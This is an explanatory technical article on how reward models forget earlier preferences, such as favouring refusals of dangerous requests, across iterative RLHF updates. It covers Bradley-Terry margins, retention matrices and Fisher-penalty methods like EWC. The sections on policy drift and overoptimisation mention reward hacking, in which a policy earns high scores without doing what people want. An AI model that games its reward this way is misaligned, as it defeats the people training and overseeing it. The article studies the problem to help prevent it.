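# Forgetting earlier preferences during iterative reward model updates

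## What a reward model learns and how an update can undo it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. A second model, the policy, writes the responses, and training shifts it towards responses that score well. The reward model learns from human comparisons of responses, and developers update it repeatedly as new comparisons arrive.

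Updating a reward model changes the same parameters that earlier comparisons shaped, so it can unintentionally weaken or reverse an earlier judgment, for instance that a refusal is better than working instructions for a poison. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets worse at old material when it trains on new material. Researchers have studied the general problem since the late 1980s. The damage is easy to miss in a reward model because users never see its scores, only the behaviour of a policy later trained on those scores.

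### From comparisons to scores

Relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma et al., *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023), so annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Collecting these labels is still expensive, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes a growing use of AI-generated labels as a substitute.

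Developers usually build the scorer from an existing language model. They attach a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, and then train on the comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ as

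$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Here $m$ is the margin. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi. One response declines and suggests asking the neighbour, and the other lists the steps. Annotators prefer the refusal, and the reward model scores it 3 and the instructions 1. The margin is 2, which the formula converts into an 88% probability that the refusal is preferred. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and a negative margin means the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

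Training looks for parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

over all comparisons. The wifi pair has a loss of 0.13 at its margin of 2. At a margin of 0 the loss would be 0.69, and at −2 it would be 2.13.

A reward model does not store such judgments individually. It computes every margin from the same shared parameters, so training on new comparisons can change old margins. Suppose the next batch of comparisons rewards thorough, step-by-step answers to questions about cooking and code. The loss on that batch has no term for the wifi pair. If training raises the scores of step-by-step instructions in general, the refusal might end up at 2.4 and the instructions at 2.9. The margin would then be −0.5 and the predicted preference for the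 refusal 38%, even though no annotator has changed their judgment.

Scores can change without the model forgetting any preferences. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both responses leaves the margin, the 88% probability and the loss unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and, under the usual objective of maximizing reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference model, the same optimal policy. Forgetting requires a change in the margins, so a developer can't infer it from a three-point drop in average scores between rounds.

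A shift does matter in one use of reward models, when developers pool responses to many prompts and keep the best-scoring ones as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted a prompt-level average from the scores of six open reward models, which left the ranking within every prompt intact. When they kept the top 30 percent of the pool, the mean helpfulness of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This is a real fault, but it is one of calibration between prompts.

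### One round, and three ways to update

Developers update reward models because policies change. As a policy trains, its responses drift away from those that the annotators compared, and the scores become unreliable just where the policy now operates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats this drift as a key trigger of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what people want. The common answer is to repeat the whole process. In the version that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi set out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a round runs as follows:

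1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators mark the response they prefer.
3. Developers combine the new comparisons with all, some or none of the old ones, and train the reward model on the result.
4. The policy trains against the updated reward model, and the next round begins.

Forgetting in the reward model depends on the third step. The safest choice is to retrain the initial model on every comparison collected so far, so that it learns from old and new pairs together. Wolfe's overview, *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, describes such joint training as the performance ceiling that other methods try to reach. But the training set grows with each round, so ten equal rounds require training on 55 batches in total, compared with ten if each batch were used only once. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) notes that shorter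 rounds give better policies but make full retraining "computationally onerous".

Their own algorithm continues training the last reward model on new comparisons only, 64 prompts at a time. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, and with added techniques for choosing informative ones, it matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. The result is impressive, but the set-up favoured sequential training. The prompts came in random order from one repository, and a fixed model simulated the annotators, so topics and standards stayed the same and only the policy's responses changed. Wolfe points out that further data from the same distribution rarely causes forgetting, while data from a different one very likely will. A team that collects safety comparisons in spring and coding comparisons in autumn changes the distribution between updates, so forgetting is more likely.

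Replay is the compromise, in which the developer continues training the last model but mixes stored earlier comparisons into the new batch, perhaps choosing them for importance or variety. Wolf and colleagues test a related method that uses a training set of constant size with a sample from every round, though they restart the reward model from the same base each time. They also test restarting it and training on only the newest comparisons. Strictly speaking, that model doesn't forget the old comparisons because it never learned them, but the effect on a policy trained with it is much the same.

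Replay and full retraining both need the old comparisons, which may no longer be available. *COPR* (2023), an early method for learning preferences in sequence, lists time, computation and privacy as reasons why full retraining is impractical in many settings. Comparisons include prompts, which can contain personal information and which a company may have promised to delete. A team that builds on somebody else's published reward model may have its parameters but not its training data. Without the old comparisons, the only way to keep the old model's judgments is to continue training from it. But *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends an image reward model to the output of newer generators, warns that direct fine-tuning on the new comparisons may cause catastrophic forgetting.

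### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting here means that a reward model loses an earlier judgment because it was trained on later data, even though nobody decided to change that judgment. Three related problems produce similar symptoms but need different fixes.

The policy can forget even if the reward model does not. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that lose part of their safety behaviour after fine-tuning on something as harmless as mathematics tutoring. Experiments in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found much less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, mainly because reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own current outputs. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting under reinforcement learning too, on a sequence of newer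 tasks that combine images and reasoning. These results all concern the policy, whereas a developer tests the reward model without it, by recomputing the reward model's margins on a fixed set of old pairs. Forgetting in the policy and in the reward model are the same problem only in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons and computes the margins from the policy's own probabilities. In one DPO experiment in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), the average margin on harmlessness comparisons fell by 23.6% after training on helpfulness.

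A policy can also exploit errors that the reward model has had all along. Wolf and colleagues study this as overoptimisation, in which the policy's scores keep rising while the quality of its responses falls. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how further rounds can make it worse. The policy produces poor responses that the reward model overrates, these responses become the next training data, and retraining reinforces the error. This counts as forgetting only if an earlier version of the reward model ranked the same pair of responses correctly. Forgetting can also lead to overoptimisation, because an update that reverses a correct judgment gives the policy a new error to exploit.

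Finally, a reversed margin can be intended, because developers sometimes change their guidelines. If the old guidelines required referring medical questions to a doctor and the new ones require answering them directly, the update should reverse the margins on the old pairs. Methods such as *PEARL* (2026) are meant to produce this kind of selective forgetting. Telling which case has occurred requires a written record of the intended changes as well as the margins.

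### The retention matrix

To check whether a reward model retains earlier preferences over several rounds of updates, developers can set aside part of each batch of comparisons and test every later version of the model on it. The results form a retention matrix, with a row for each version of the model and a column for each batch. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced this form of evaluation for classifiers. The numbers below are invented. They give the share of held-out pairs that the reward model orders as the annotators did. Guessing would score 50%.

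| Reward model after | Batch 1: dangerous requests | Batch 2: summaries | Batch 3: medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 60% | 52% |
| Round 2 | 82% | 76% | 55% |
| Round 3 | 71% | 79% | 74% |

The diagonal shows how well the model learned each batch when it was new. Below the diagonal stands what became of that learning. Backward transfer is the later accuracy on an old batch minus the accuracy when the model first learned it: 71 − 80 = −9 points for dangerous requests, and 79 − 76 = +3 for summaries. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average these differences over all batches but the last. With $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on batch $j$ after round $i$, and $T$ rounds in all,

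$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right),$$

which here comes to −3. The average looks mild because better summaries have paid for worse safety, and a developer who cares about dangerous requests should read the columns one by one. A common variant measures the fall from the best earlier accuracy and not from the first. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports both. On dangerous requests the variant gives a loss of 11 points, since accuracy had risen to 82% before it fell.

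Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. A pair whose margin falls from 2 to 0.1 still counts as correct, though the next update may well make the margin negative, so any such table should report the average margin alongside accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) prints a real matrix for successive reward models of a deployed chat system.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed how much the order of the data alone can reduce accuracy. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits in twenty tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass, accuracy was 83% when all the examples were shuffled together, but 53% when the tasks came one after another, with backward transfer of −8 points. Five passes over each task raised the shuffled result to 89% but lowered the sequential one to 43%, and backward transfer fell to −40 points. Developers commonly train reward models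 for a single pass to avoid overfitting. This may also limit forgetting, although rotated digits are very different from human preferences.

### Curvature

Updates of the same size can do very different amounts of harm to earlier preferences, depending on which parameters they change. Training can move some parameters freely because they hardly affect the old comparisons, but a small change to others shrinks or reverses many of the old margins at once. This sensitivity is called curvature, and it measures how steeply the loss on the old data rises as the parameters move away from their old values.

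Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, define forgetting as the rise in the old loss and approximate it near the point where the old training ended. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters at that point, $\theta$ the parameters after the update, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss at $\theta^*$. Then

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

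The old loss rises by half the squared displacement, weighted by curvature. There is no slope term because training ideally stops at a minimum, where the slope is zero. Suppose an update moves one parameter by 0.1 and the curvature in that direction is 100. The old loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5, which would raise an average loss from 0.13 to 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that guesses. With a curvature of 0.01, the same step would add 0.00005.

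Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on digit images with scrambled pixels, comparing training settings that favour flat valleys with settings that do not. On their measure, forgetting of the first task was 1.6 when they used the flat-valley settings for both tasks and 19.4 when they used them for neither. Using them only for the first task gave 4.8, and using them only for the second gave 12.5. The settings for the first task therefore mattered more in this test than those for the second. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models and finds lower curvature for the safety dataset that its models forgot least.

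Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's approximation can be arbitrarily bad far from the old optimum. They rely on the observation that large networks tend to have well-behaved losses around their minima. A reward model trained for one pass over its data may also not have reached a minimum, in which case the slope is not zero and the formula omits the slope's effect on the loss.

Springer and colleagues, who derive an equivalent formula for the safety skills of a policy, argue that a model's size does not protect it from this damage. If only a few directions are steep, a random step in a space of a billion dimensions will almost certainly miss them, but updates are not random. The curvature of the new task's loss can steer training into the steep directions even when the first steps avoid them. Under their assumptions, the damage in early training grows with the fourth power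 of training time. Their theorem assumes this coupling between the new task and the safety-relevant parameters, and does not establish whether reward models have it.

A developer who knew $H$ could allow movement in the flat directions and penalise it in the steep ones, without keeping any old comparisons. But $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that makes $10^{18}$ entries, or about two million terabytes at two bytes each, while the model itself takes up two gigabytes. *Chained Tuning* estimates only the largest curvature, which doesn't require writing out the matrix, but a developer cannot work out from that one number which parameters to hold still. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known penalty of this kind, stores one number for each parameter and ignores all interactions between parameters.

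## Protecting old judgments with a Fisher penalty

EWC adds a term to the new loss that grows as the parameters move away from their values at the end of the old training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared the term to a spring that anchors each parameter to its old value. The spring is stiffer the more the old task depends on the parameter. A developer can delete the old data after using it once to measure the stiffness.

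### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Call the old comparisons A and the new ones B. An ideal update would find the parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given both. If A and B are independent for any given parameters, Bayes' rule splits the log-probability into two parts:

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) + \text{constant}.$$

The first part is the log-likelihood of the new comparisons, which is the negative of their total loss. The second is the posterior given A, which measures how plausible each parameter setting is given only the old comparisons. A developer who could store this function would get the same result as from retraining on A and B together. But a neural network's posterior is a complicated function of all its parameters at once, and nobody can compute it exactly.

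The next step is therefore Laplace's approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. The log-posterior has a peak at $\theta^*$, where the old training ended, so close to it only the curvature matters. With $N_A$ for the number of old comparisons and $H$ for the curvature of their average loss, and leaving aside any prior on the parameters,

$$\log p(\theta \mid A) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{N_A}{2}\,(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

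The quadratic that measures forgetting also describes how probable different parameter values are given the old data. These data constrain the parameters tightly in directions where the quadratic is steep and only loosely where it is flat.

EWC then replaces $H$ with the Fisher information $F$, the average outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons: $F$ equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it requires only first derivatives, and it is never negative in any direction. The last property matters if training stops before it reaches a minimum, because $H$ could then be negative in some directions, and a penalty built from it would shrink as the parameters moved away from their old values in those directions.

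Finally, EWC keeps only the diagonal of $F$, which holds each parameter's average squared gradient $F_i$. The loss for the new round becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2.$$

If $\mathcal{L}_B$ and $F$ are both averages over comparisons, the derivation gives $\lambda = N_A/N_B$, which is 10 for 20,000 old comparisons and 2,000 new ones. In practice, developers tune $\lambda$ by experiment, partly to compensate for errors in the approximation. The penalty requires storing two numbers per parameter, the anchor $\theta^*_i$ and the stiffness $F_i$, which take up four gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters at two bytes per number. If there is a third round of data, developers must also decide how to combine the penalties.

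### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network's performance on the first task dropped soon after training on the second began. Penalizing changes to every parameter equally preserved much more of that performance, but the network could not learn the second task properly. When the penalty was weighted by Fisher information, the network retained the first task and learned the second, and its error rates grew only modestly as more tasks followed. Earlier methods had achieved reasonable results on at most two scramblings.

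In a harder test, one agent learned ten Atari video games in random order and returned to each several times. The researchers scored each game from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or better, and added up the scores. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, so the agent could never play more than one game well at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it fell short of ten separate networks trained on one game each. Besides EWC, the agent had a replay buffer for each game, a module that recognised which game it was playing, and a few parameters reserved for each game.

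The researchers suspected that their Fisher estimates of parameter importance caused the shortfall, and tested them by adding noise to the parameters of an agent trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on the parameters with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher diagonal did carry information about importance. They then confined the noise to directions that had no effect according to the Fisher estimate. This did as much damage as the noise on the low-Fisher parameters, so they concluded that the method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

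### The Fisher information of a reward model

EWC carries over to reward models because the Bradley-Terry model is a classifier with two possible answers. Write $\sigma(m)$ for the probability that it assigns to the preferred response at margin $m$, and let

$$g = \nabla_\theta r(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_r)$$

be the difference between the gradients of the two scores. If the annotator chooses $y_c$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is $(1-\sigma(m))\,g$. If the annotator chooses $y_r$, it is $-\sigma(m)\,g$. Weighting the two outer products by the model's own probabilities gives

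$$\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))^2\,gg^{\top} + (1-\sigma(m))\,\sigma(m)^2\,gg^{\top} = \sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))\,gg^{\top}.$$

The Fisher information is the average of this expression over the old comparisons:

$$F = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{n=1}^{N_A} \sigma(m_n)\,(1-\sigma(m_n))\,g_n g_n^{\top}.$$

The factor in front is 0.25 for a tie and 0.105 at a margin of 2, so pairs that the model already orders confidently contribute less to the penalty. The vector $g$ shows how the margin changes with each parameter. Effects that are equal on both scores cancel out of $g$, so the penalty does not prevent a constant in the final layer from drifting.

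Each comparison contributes a single direction to the Fisher matrix. Five thousand comparisons can therefore constrain at most five thousand directions, even in a model with a billion parameters, and the model can move in every other direction to fit new preferences. The diagonal approximation restricts this freedom because it penalizes changes to every parameter that affects any old margin, even when several parameters could change together without altering any of those margins.

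### An example with two parameters

Take a reward model that scores a response as $\theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2$, where $f_1$ is 1 if the response declines the request and $f_2$ is 1 if it suggests a legitimate alternative. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the preferred response does both and the rejected one, which lists the steps, does neither. The features of such safety pairs differ by (1, 1), and the margin is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. Suppose that the old training ended at (1, 1), with a margin of 2 and a predicted preference of 88% for the refusal. This is a true minimum if 88% of the annotators chose the refusal. Here $g$ is (1, 1), so

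$$F = 0.105\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries show that predictions on the old pairs depend only on the sum of the two parameters, so a decrease in $\theta_1$ does not affect them if $\theta_2$ increases by the same amount.

In the next round, annotators mark down needless refusals of harmless requests. The new data pull $\theta_1$ towards −1, with the same strength as the penalty, and do not involve $\theta_2$. With the full matrix and $\lambda = 1$, the update minimises

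$$\frac{0.105}{2}\left[(\theta_1+1)^2 + (\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2\right].$$

Both squares are zero at (−1, 3). The model has learned the new preference completely, and the old margin is still −1 + 3 = 2. With the diagonal alone, the update minimises

$$\frac{0.105}{2}\left[(\theta_1+1)^2 + (\theta_1-1)^2 + (\theta_2-1)^2\right].$$

Now nothing moves $\theta_2$ away from 1, and $\theta_1$ settles at 0, halfway between its old value and its new target. The margin falls to 1, and the predicted preference for the refusal falls to 73%. The model has learned only half of the new preference.

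The diagonal has dropped the link between the parameters. It charges 0.42 for the move to (−1, 3), which does no damage to the old pairs. It also charges too little for movements that do. If both parameters fall by 0.5, the margin falls by 1, but the diagonal penalty is only half of what the full matrix would charge. A different $\lambda$ does not help, because it only shifts the loss from one preference to the other:

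| Penalty | New preference learned | Old margin | Preference for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 75% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 1$ | 50% | 1 | 73% |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 3$ | 25% | 1.5 | 82% |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 9$ | 10% | 1.8 | 86% |
| Full matrix, any $\lambda$ above 0 | 100% | 2 | 88% |

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that EWC reduced but did not stop forgetting in a reinforcement learning agent, and that changing the penalty settings made no significant difference. It suggests this is because a stronger penalty also makes new tasks harder to learn.

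Even the full Fisher matrix protects only the judgments in the comparisons used to compute it. At the old parameters, a refusal that suggests no alternative scored 1 and the instructions scored 0, so the predicted preference for the refusal was 73%. At (−1, 3), the refusal scores −1 and the preference drops to 27%. The old comparisons contained no refusals of this type, so the curvature could not reflect this change. The same error could occur after retraining on both batches. Teams that rely on such a penalty should therefore compute it from comparisons that cover the variants they care about, and test the reward model on other comparisons.

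### When the diagonal is good enough

*Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) proves general versions of both outcomes. For a model whose output is linear in its parameters, trained with squared error, a penalty with the full curvature and $\lambda = 1$ gives exactly the same result as training on all the data together. But on some pairs of simple classification tasks, EWC's error rate is at least one and a half times the best achievable, whatever the value of $\lambda$ and however much data the developer has.

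The positive result does not quite cover even linear reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss is not a squared error and its curvature changes with the margin. In the two-parameter example, the curvature at a margin of 2 predicts a rise of 0.21 in the old loss if the margin falls to 0, but the actual rise is 0.33.

Heckel also asked why EWC does so well on scrambled digits. In a network with 397,510 parameters, it performed almost as well as training on all ten tasks together. Even giving all parameters within a layer the same stiffness fell only 2% short, once he had tuned the value for each layer. Yet the diagonal poorly approximated the true curvature, which had far fewer independent directions than the network had parameters. He argues that scrambling makes the tasks unusually compatible. Each new scrambling moves the useful information into a direction almost at right angles to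 the earlier ones, and most pixels are either fully black or fully white, so the features matter about equally. He proved that EWC can be optimal under idealised versions of these conditions.

Comparisons about safety and helpfulness often concern the same features of a response, such as whether it refuses, but favour opposite behaviour. So Heckel's other benchmark, in which a model learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, might be a better guide to what happens when tasks compete. EWC failed badly on that benchmark, while a penalty that approximated the curvature better did almost as well as training on all the data.

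### Storing some of the links

Several methods keep part of the off-diagonal information that the diagonal approximation discards. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 17 million weights, illustrates the computing resources they need.

| Form of curvature | Numbers stored for the layer | Links between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 17 million | None |
| Kronecker-factored | 34 million | All pairs within the layer, in simplified form |
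| Diagonal plus 50 directions | 856 million | Those in the 50 retained directions |
| Full | 280 trillion | All |

The Kronecker-factored form stores two tables for each layer, one for pairs of inputs and one for pairs of outputs, instead of the link between every pair of weights. This works because, for a single example, the gradient of the weight between input $j$ and output $i$ is the input's value times the gradient at the output. The link between any two weights in the layer is therefore a product of two inputs times a product of two output gradients, so a developer can compute it when needed by multiplying one entry from each table. For a whole dataset, the method averages the two tables separately, as if inputs and output gradients were independent. It ignores all links between layers.

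A reward model compares two responses by running both through the same weights, token by token, and subtracting one score from the other. The gradient for a layer's weights is therefore a difference of two sums of outer products, each between a token's input to the layer and its backpropagated gradient. This makes the Kronecker factorisation of the Fisher matrix only approximate below the final layer, even for a single pair.

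Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the Kronecker form on a sequence of 50 scrambled-digit tasks, using a deliberately small network. The Kronecker form averaged more than 90% accuracy, almost as good as joint training and substantially better than the diagonal. They found a $\lambda$ at which the network with the Kronecker form did about equally well on the first task and the latest, but found no such $\lambda$ for the diagonal.

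They also trained a network on five image datasets in turn, from handwritten digits to photographs. With EWC, its final accuracy was 97.8% on the first dataset and 53.3% on the last. Using Kronecker factors in the same penalty raised accuracy on the last dataset to 58.8% and left accuracy on the first unchanged. On this sequence, the more accurate curvature mainly helped the network learn new data. The two-parameter example shows the same effect, since most of the diagonal's springs resist harmless movements.

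Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, found much larger gaps on sequences of 20 tasks. The table shows the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. Each task in the last benchmark involves sorting small photographs by which of five kinds of object they show.

| Tasks | Passes over each task | No penalty | EWC | Kronecker | Joint training |
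|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | 1 | 59.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% | 96.8% |
| Scrambled digits | 32 | 52.6% | 56.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 41.9% | 47.7% | 69.1% | 97.2% |
| Rotated digits | 32 | 46.6% | 62.4% | 81.9% | 97.2% |
| Photographs | 1 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 62.6% |
| Photographs | 32 | 38.0% | 44.0% | 59.9% | 62.6% |

EWC's result on scrambled digits is surprisingly poor, given that Heckel found it came close to joint training on the same kind of task. The studies differ in several ways, including the number of tasks and network shape. Spare network capacity is probably part of the explanation, because Heckel also found EWC far behind a more accurate penalty in a much smaller model. The single-pass rows are the most relevant to reward models, which developers commonly train for one pass. On the photographs, none of the penalties made much difference after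 one pass, perhaps because the network had learned little that they could protect. The Kronecker method took five times as much computing time as EWC on the digits and ten times as much on the photographs.

Low-rank methods keep the diagonal and add a limited number of steep directions, which may involve weights in different layers. The version in *Efficient Weight-Space Laplace-Gaussian Filtering and Smoothing for Sequential Deep Learning* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) stores $D + Dk + k^2$ numbers for $D$ parameters and $k$ directions. After each task, it merges the new directions with the old ones and keeps only the $k$ steepest. On two digit-recognition benchmarks, it did slightly better than EWC and about as well as the Kronecker form.

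This format suits reward models in one respect. The computation needed for each example grows with the number of outputs, and a comparison has only one, the margin. In the two-parameter example, a single direction, (1, 1), captures the curvature completely. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one direction in the penalty for image generators. But thousands of varied comparisons produce thousands of directions, and each direction contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a reward model with a billion parameters, 50 directions take up 100 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sliwa and colleagues warn that their method may be infeasible for models with millions of parameters, which would rule out most language models unless the developer trains only a small part of the network.

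Heckel's own method also stores a limited number of vectors, but each is a random mix of the gradients of all the old examples rather than one of the steepest directions. With 100 such vectors per task, it came close to joint training on the digits learned in pairs. Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme (2025), in *Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods*, start from EWC's diagonal and correct it by measuring the curvature along randomly sampled directions around the old optimum. Across four benchmarks, their method halved EWC's forgetting and improved on its performance by 8% on average.

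### Why longer training can undo the protection

Better storage reduces only one source of error. Yin and colleagues proved a condition under which a small training step on the penalised loss is sure to reduce the true loss on old and new data together. For one old task and one new one, it requires

$$\text{size of the gradient} > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta d + \rho d^2\right).$$

The gradient here is that of the average of the new loss and the approximate old loss. $d$ is the distance of the parameters from the anchor, $\delta$ bounds the error in the stored curvature, and $\rho$ bounds how fast the true curvature changes as the parameters move. In the two-parameter example, the diagonal's error $\delta$ is 0.105, as large as the entries it keeps. If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and Yin and colleagues construct cases in which lowering the penalised loss then raises the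 true loss.

Training itself tends to break the condition, because the gradient shrinks as the penalised loss approaches its minimum while the distance from the anchor usually grows. Once the condition fails, further steps may damage the old task even as they lower the penalised loss. Yin and colleagues observed what looks like this effect on the photographs, where average accuracy fell between 32 and 128 passes per task, from 44.0% to 37.0% with EWC and from 59.9% to 53.1% with the Kronecker method. They suggest that stopping early sometimes helps. For a reward model, a sensible rule would be to stop when margins on held-out old pairs begin to fall, even if the penalised loss is still improving.

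### Curvature estimates in existing reward models

Researchers have already computed such curvature for language reward models, but for a different purpose. The Laplace approximation gives a distribution over parameters and therefore a range of plausible scores for each response. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used this range to make a reward model more cautious. They trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additional ones called an adapter. They then estimated the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss over the adapter. If $\Sigma$ is the inverse of that curvature, with a small constant added to the diagonal beforehand, the variance of a score is

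$$\Lambda(x,y) = \nabla r(x,y)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla r(x,y).$$

The variance is large when the score depends on directions that the training comparisons barely constrained. Yang and colleagues lowered each score in proportion to its variance or standard deviation. They tested this on a reward model with 70 million parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter model as a substitute for true human preferences. For each prompt, they generated thousands of responses and picked the one with the highest score. With enough responses to choose from, the uncorrected reward model led to overoptimisation, which the correction considerably reduced.

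A full EWC penalty would use the same curvature matrix used to compute $\Sigma$, so a team with these uncertainty estimates already has most of what it needs to protect old judgments. The team would have to continue training the same adapter in the next round. If it merges the adapter into the base model and starts a new one, the stored curvature refers to parameters that no longer exist separately.

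In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) computed curvature more accurately but for fewer parameters, to choose informative comparisons for annotators. They considered the curvature of the whole network impractical to compute over repeated rounds, partly because each new estimate requires a pass over a growing dataset. So they froze the language model and computed the exact curvature of only the final layer, which has about 512 parameters. The full matrix has some 262,000 entries and takes up about half a megabyte at two bytes each.

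With the language model frozen, the score is a weighted sum of 512 fixed features, so this reward model is a larger version of the two-parameter example. A penalty that keeps every link between the weights would need very little compute or memory here. However, a new round could only reweight existing features, so the model could not learn new ones. If the developer also trains the rest of the network, the features change and the stored curvature of the final layer becomes outdated.

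*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty methods for reward models and lists two main uses for them: discounting or filtering out uncertain scores, and selecting which comparisons to collect. It does not list retaining earlier preferences. No published experiment appears to apply EWC to an explicit language reward model over several rounds.

The closest studies either protect something other than a reward model or use a method other than a Fisher penalty. *COPR* includes EWC as a baseline for learning preferences in sequence, but applies it to a policy during supervised fine-tuning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* also protects a policy, and saves computation by using the distance each parameter has moved in place of Fisher values. *φ-DPO* (2026) calls incremental learning of a reward model at each step "not feasible" and trains the policy directly on preferences, although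 Asghari and colleagues did update a reward model step by step. *HPSv3++* updates an explicit reward model, but for images, and uses orthogonal gradient descent, which removes from each update the part along stored gradients from the old data.

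## Adding up curvature over many rounds

The derivation of EWC covers one old batch of comparisons and one new one. After the second round, a developer has two sets of old parameters and Fisher values. There are several ways to combine them into a penalty for the third round. The choice determines how much each earlier batch counts, and its effects grow with every update.

### A separate anchor for every round

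In the original version of EWC, each finished round leaves behind its own set of springs. Write $\mathcal{L}_k$ for the loss on the comparisons of round $k$, $\theta^*_j$ for the parameters at the end of round $j$, and $F_{j,i}$ for the Fisher value of parameter $i$ in that round. Round $k$ then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j<k}\sum_i F_{j,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{j,i})^2.$$

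For a model with a billion parameters, every round adds four gigabytes of anchors and Fisher values, so the eleventh round needs 40. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) calls this growth an important limitation for a method that should run indefinitely. The growth is avoidable because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted, the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. For example, two equally stiff springs anchored at 1 and 0 act exactly like one spring of double stiffness anchored at 0.5. A developer can therefore store only the merged penalty and get the same result.

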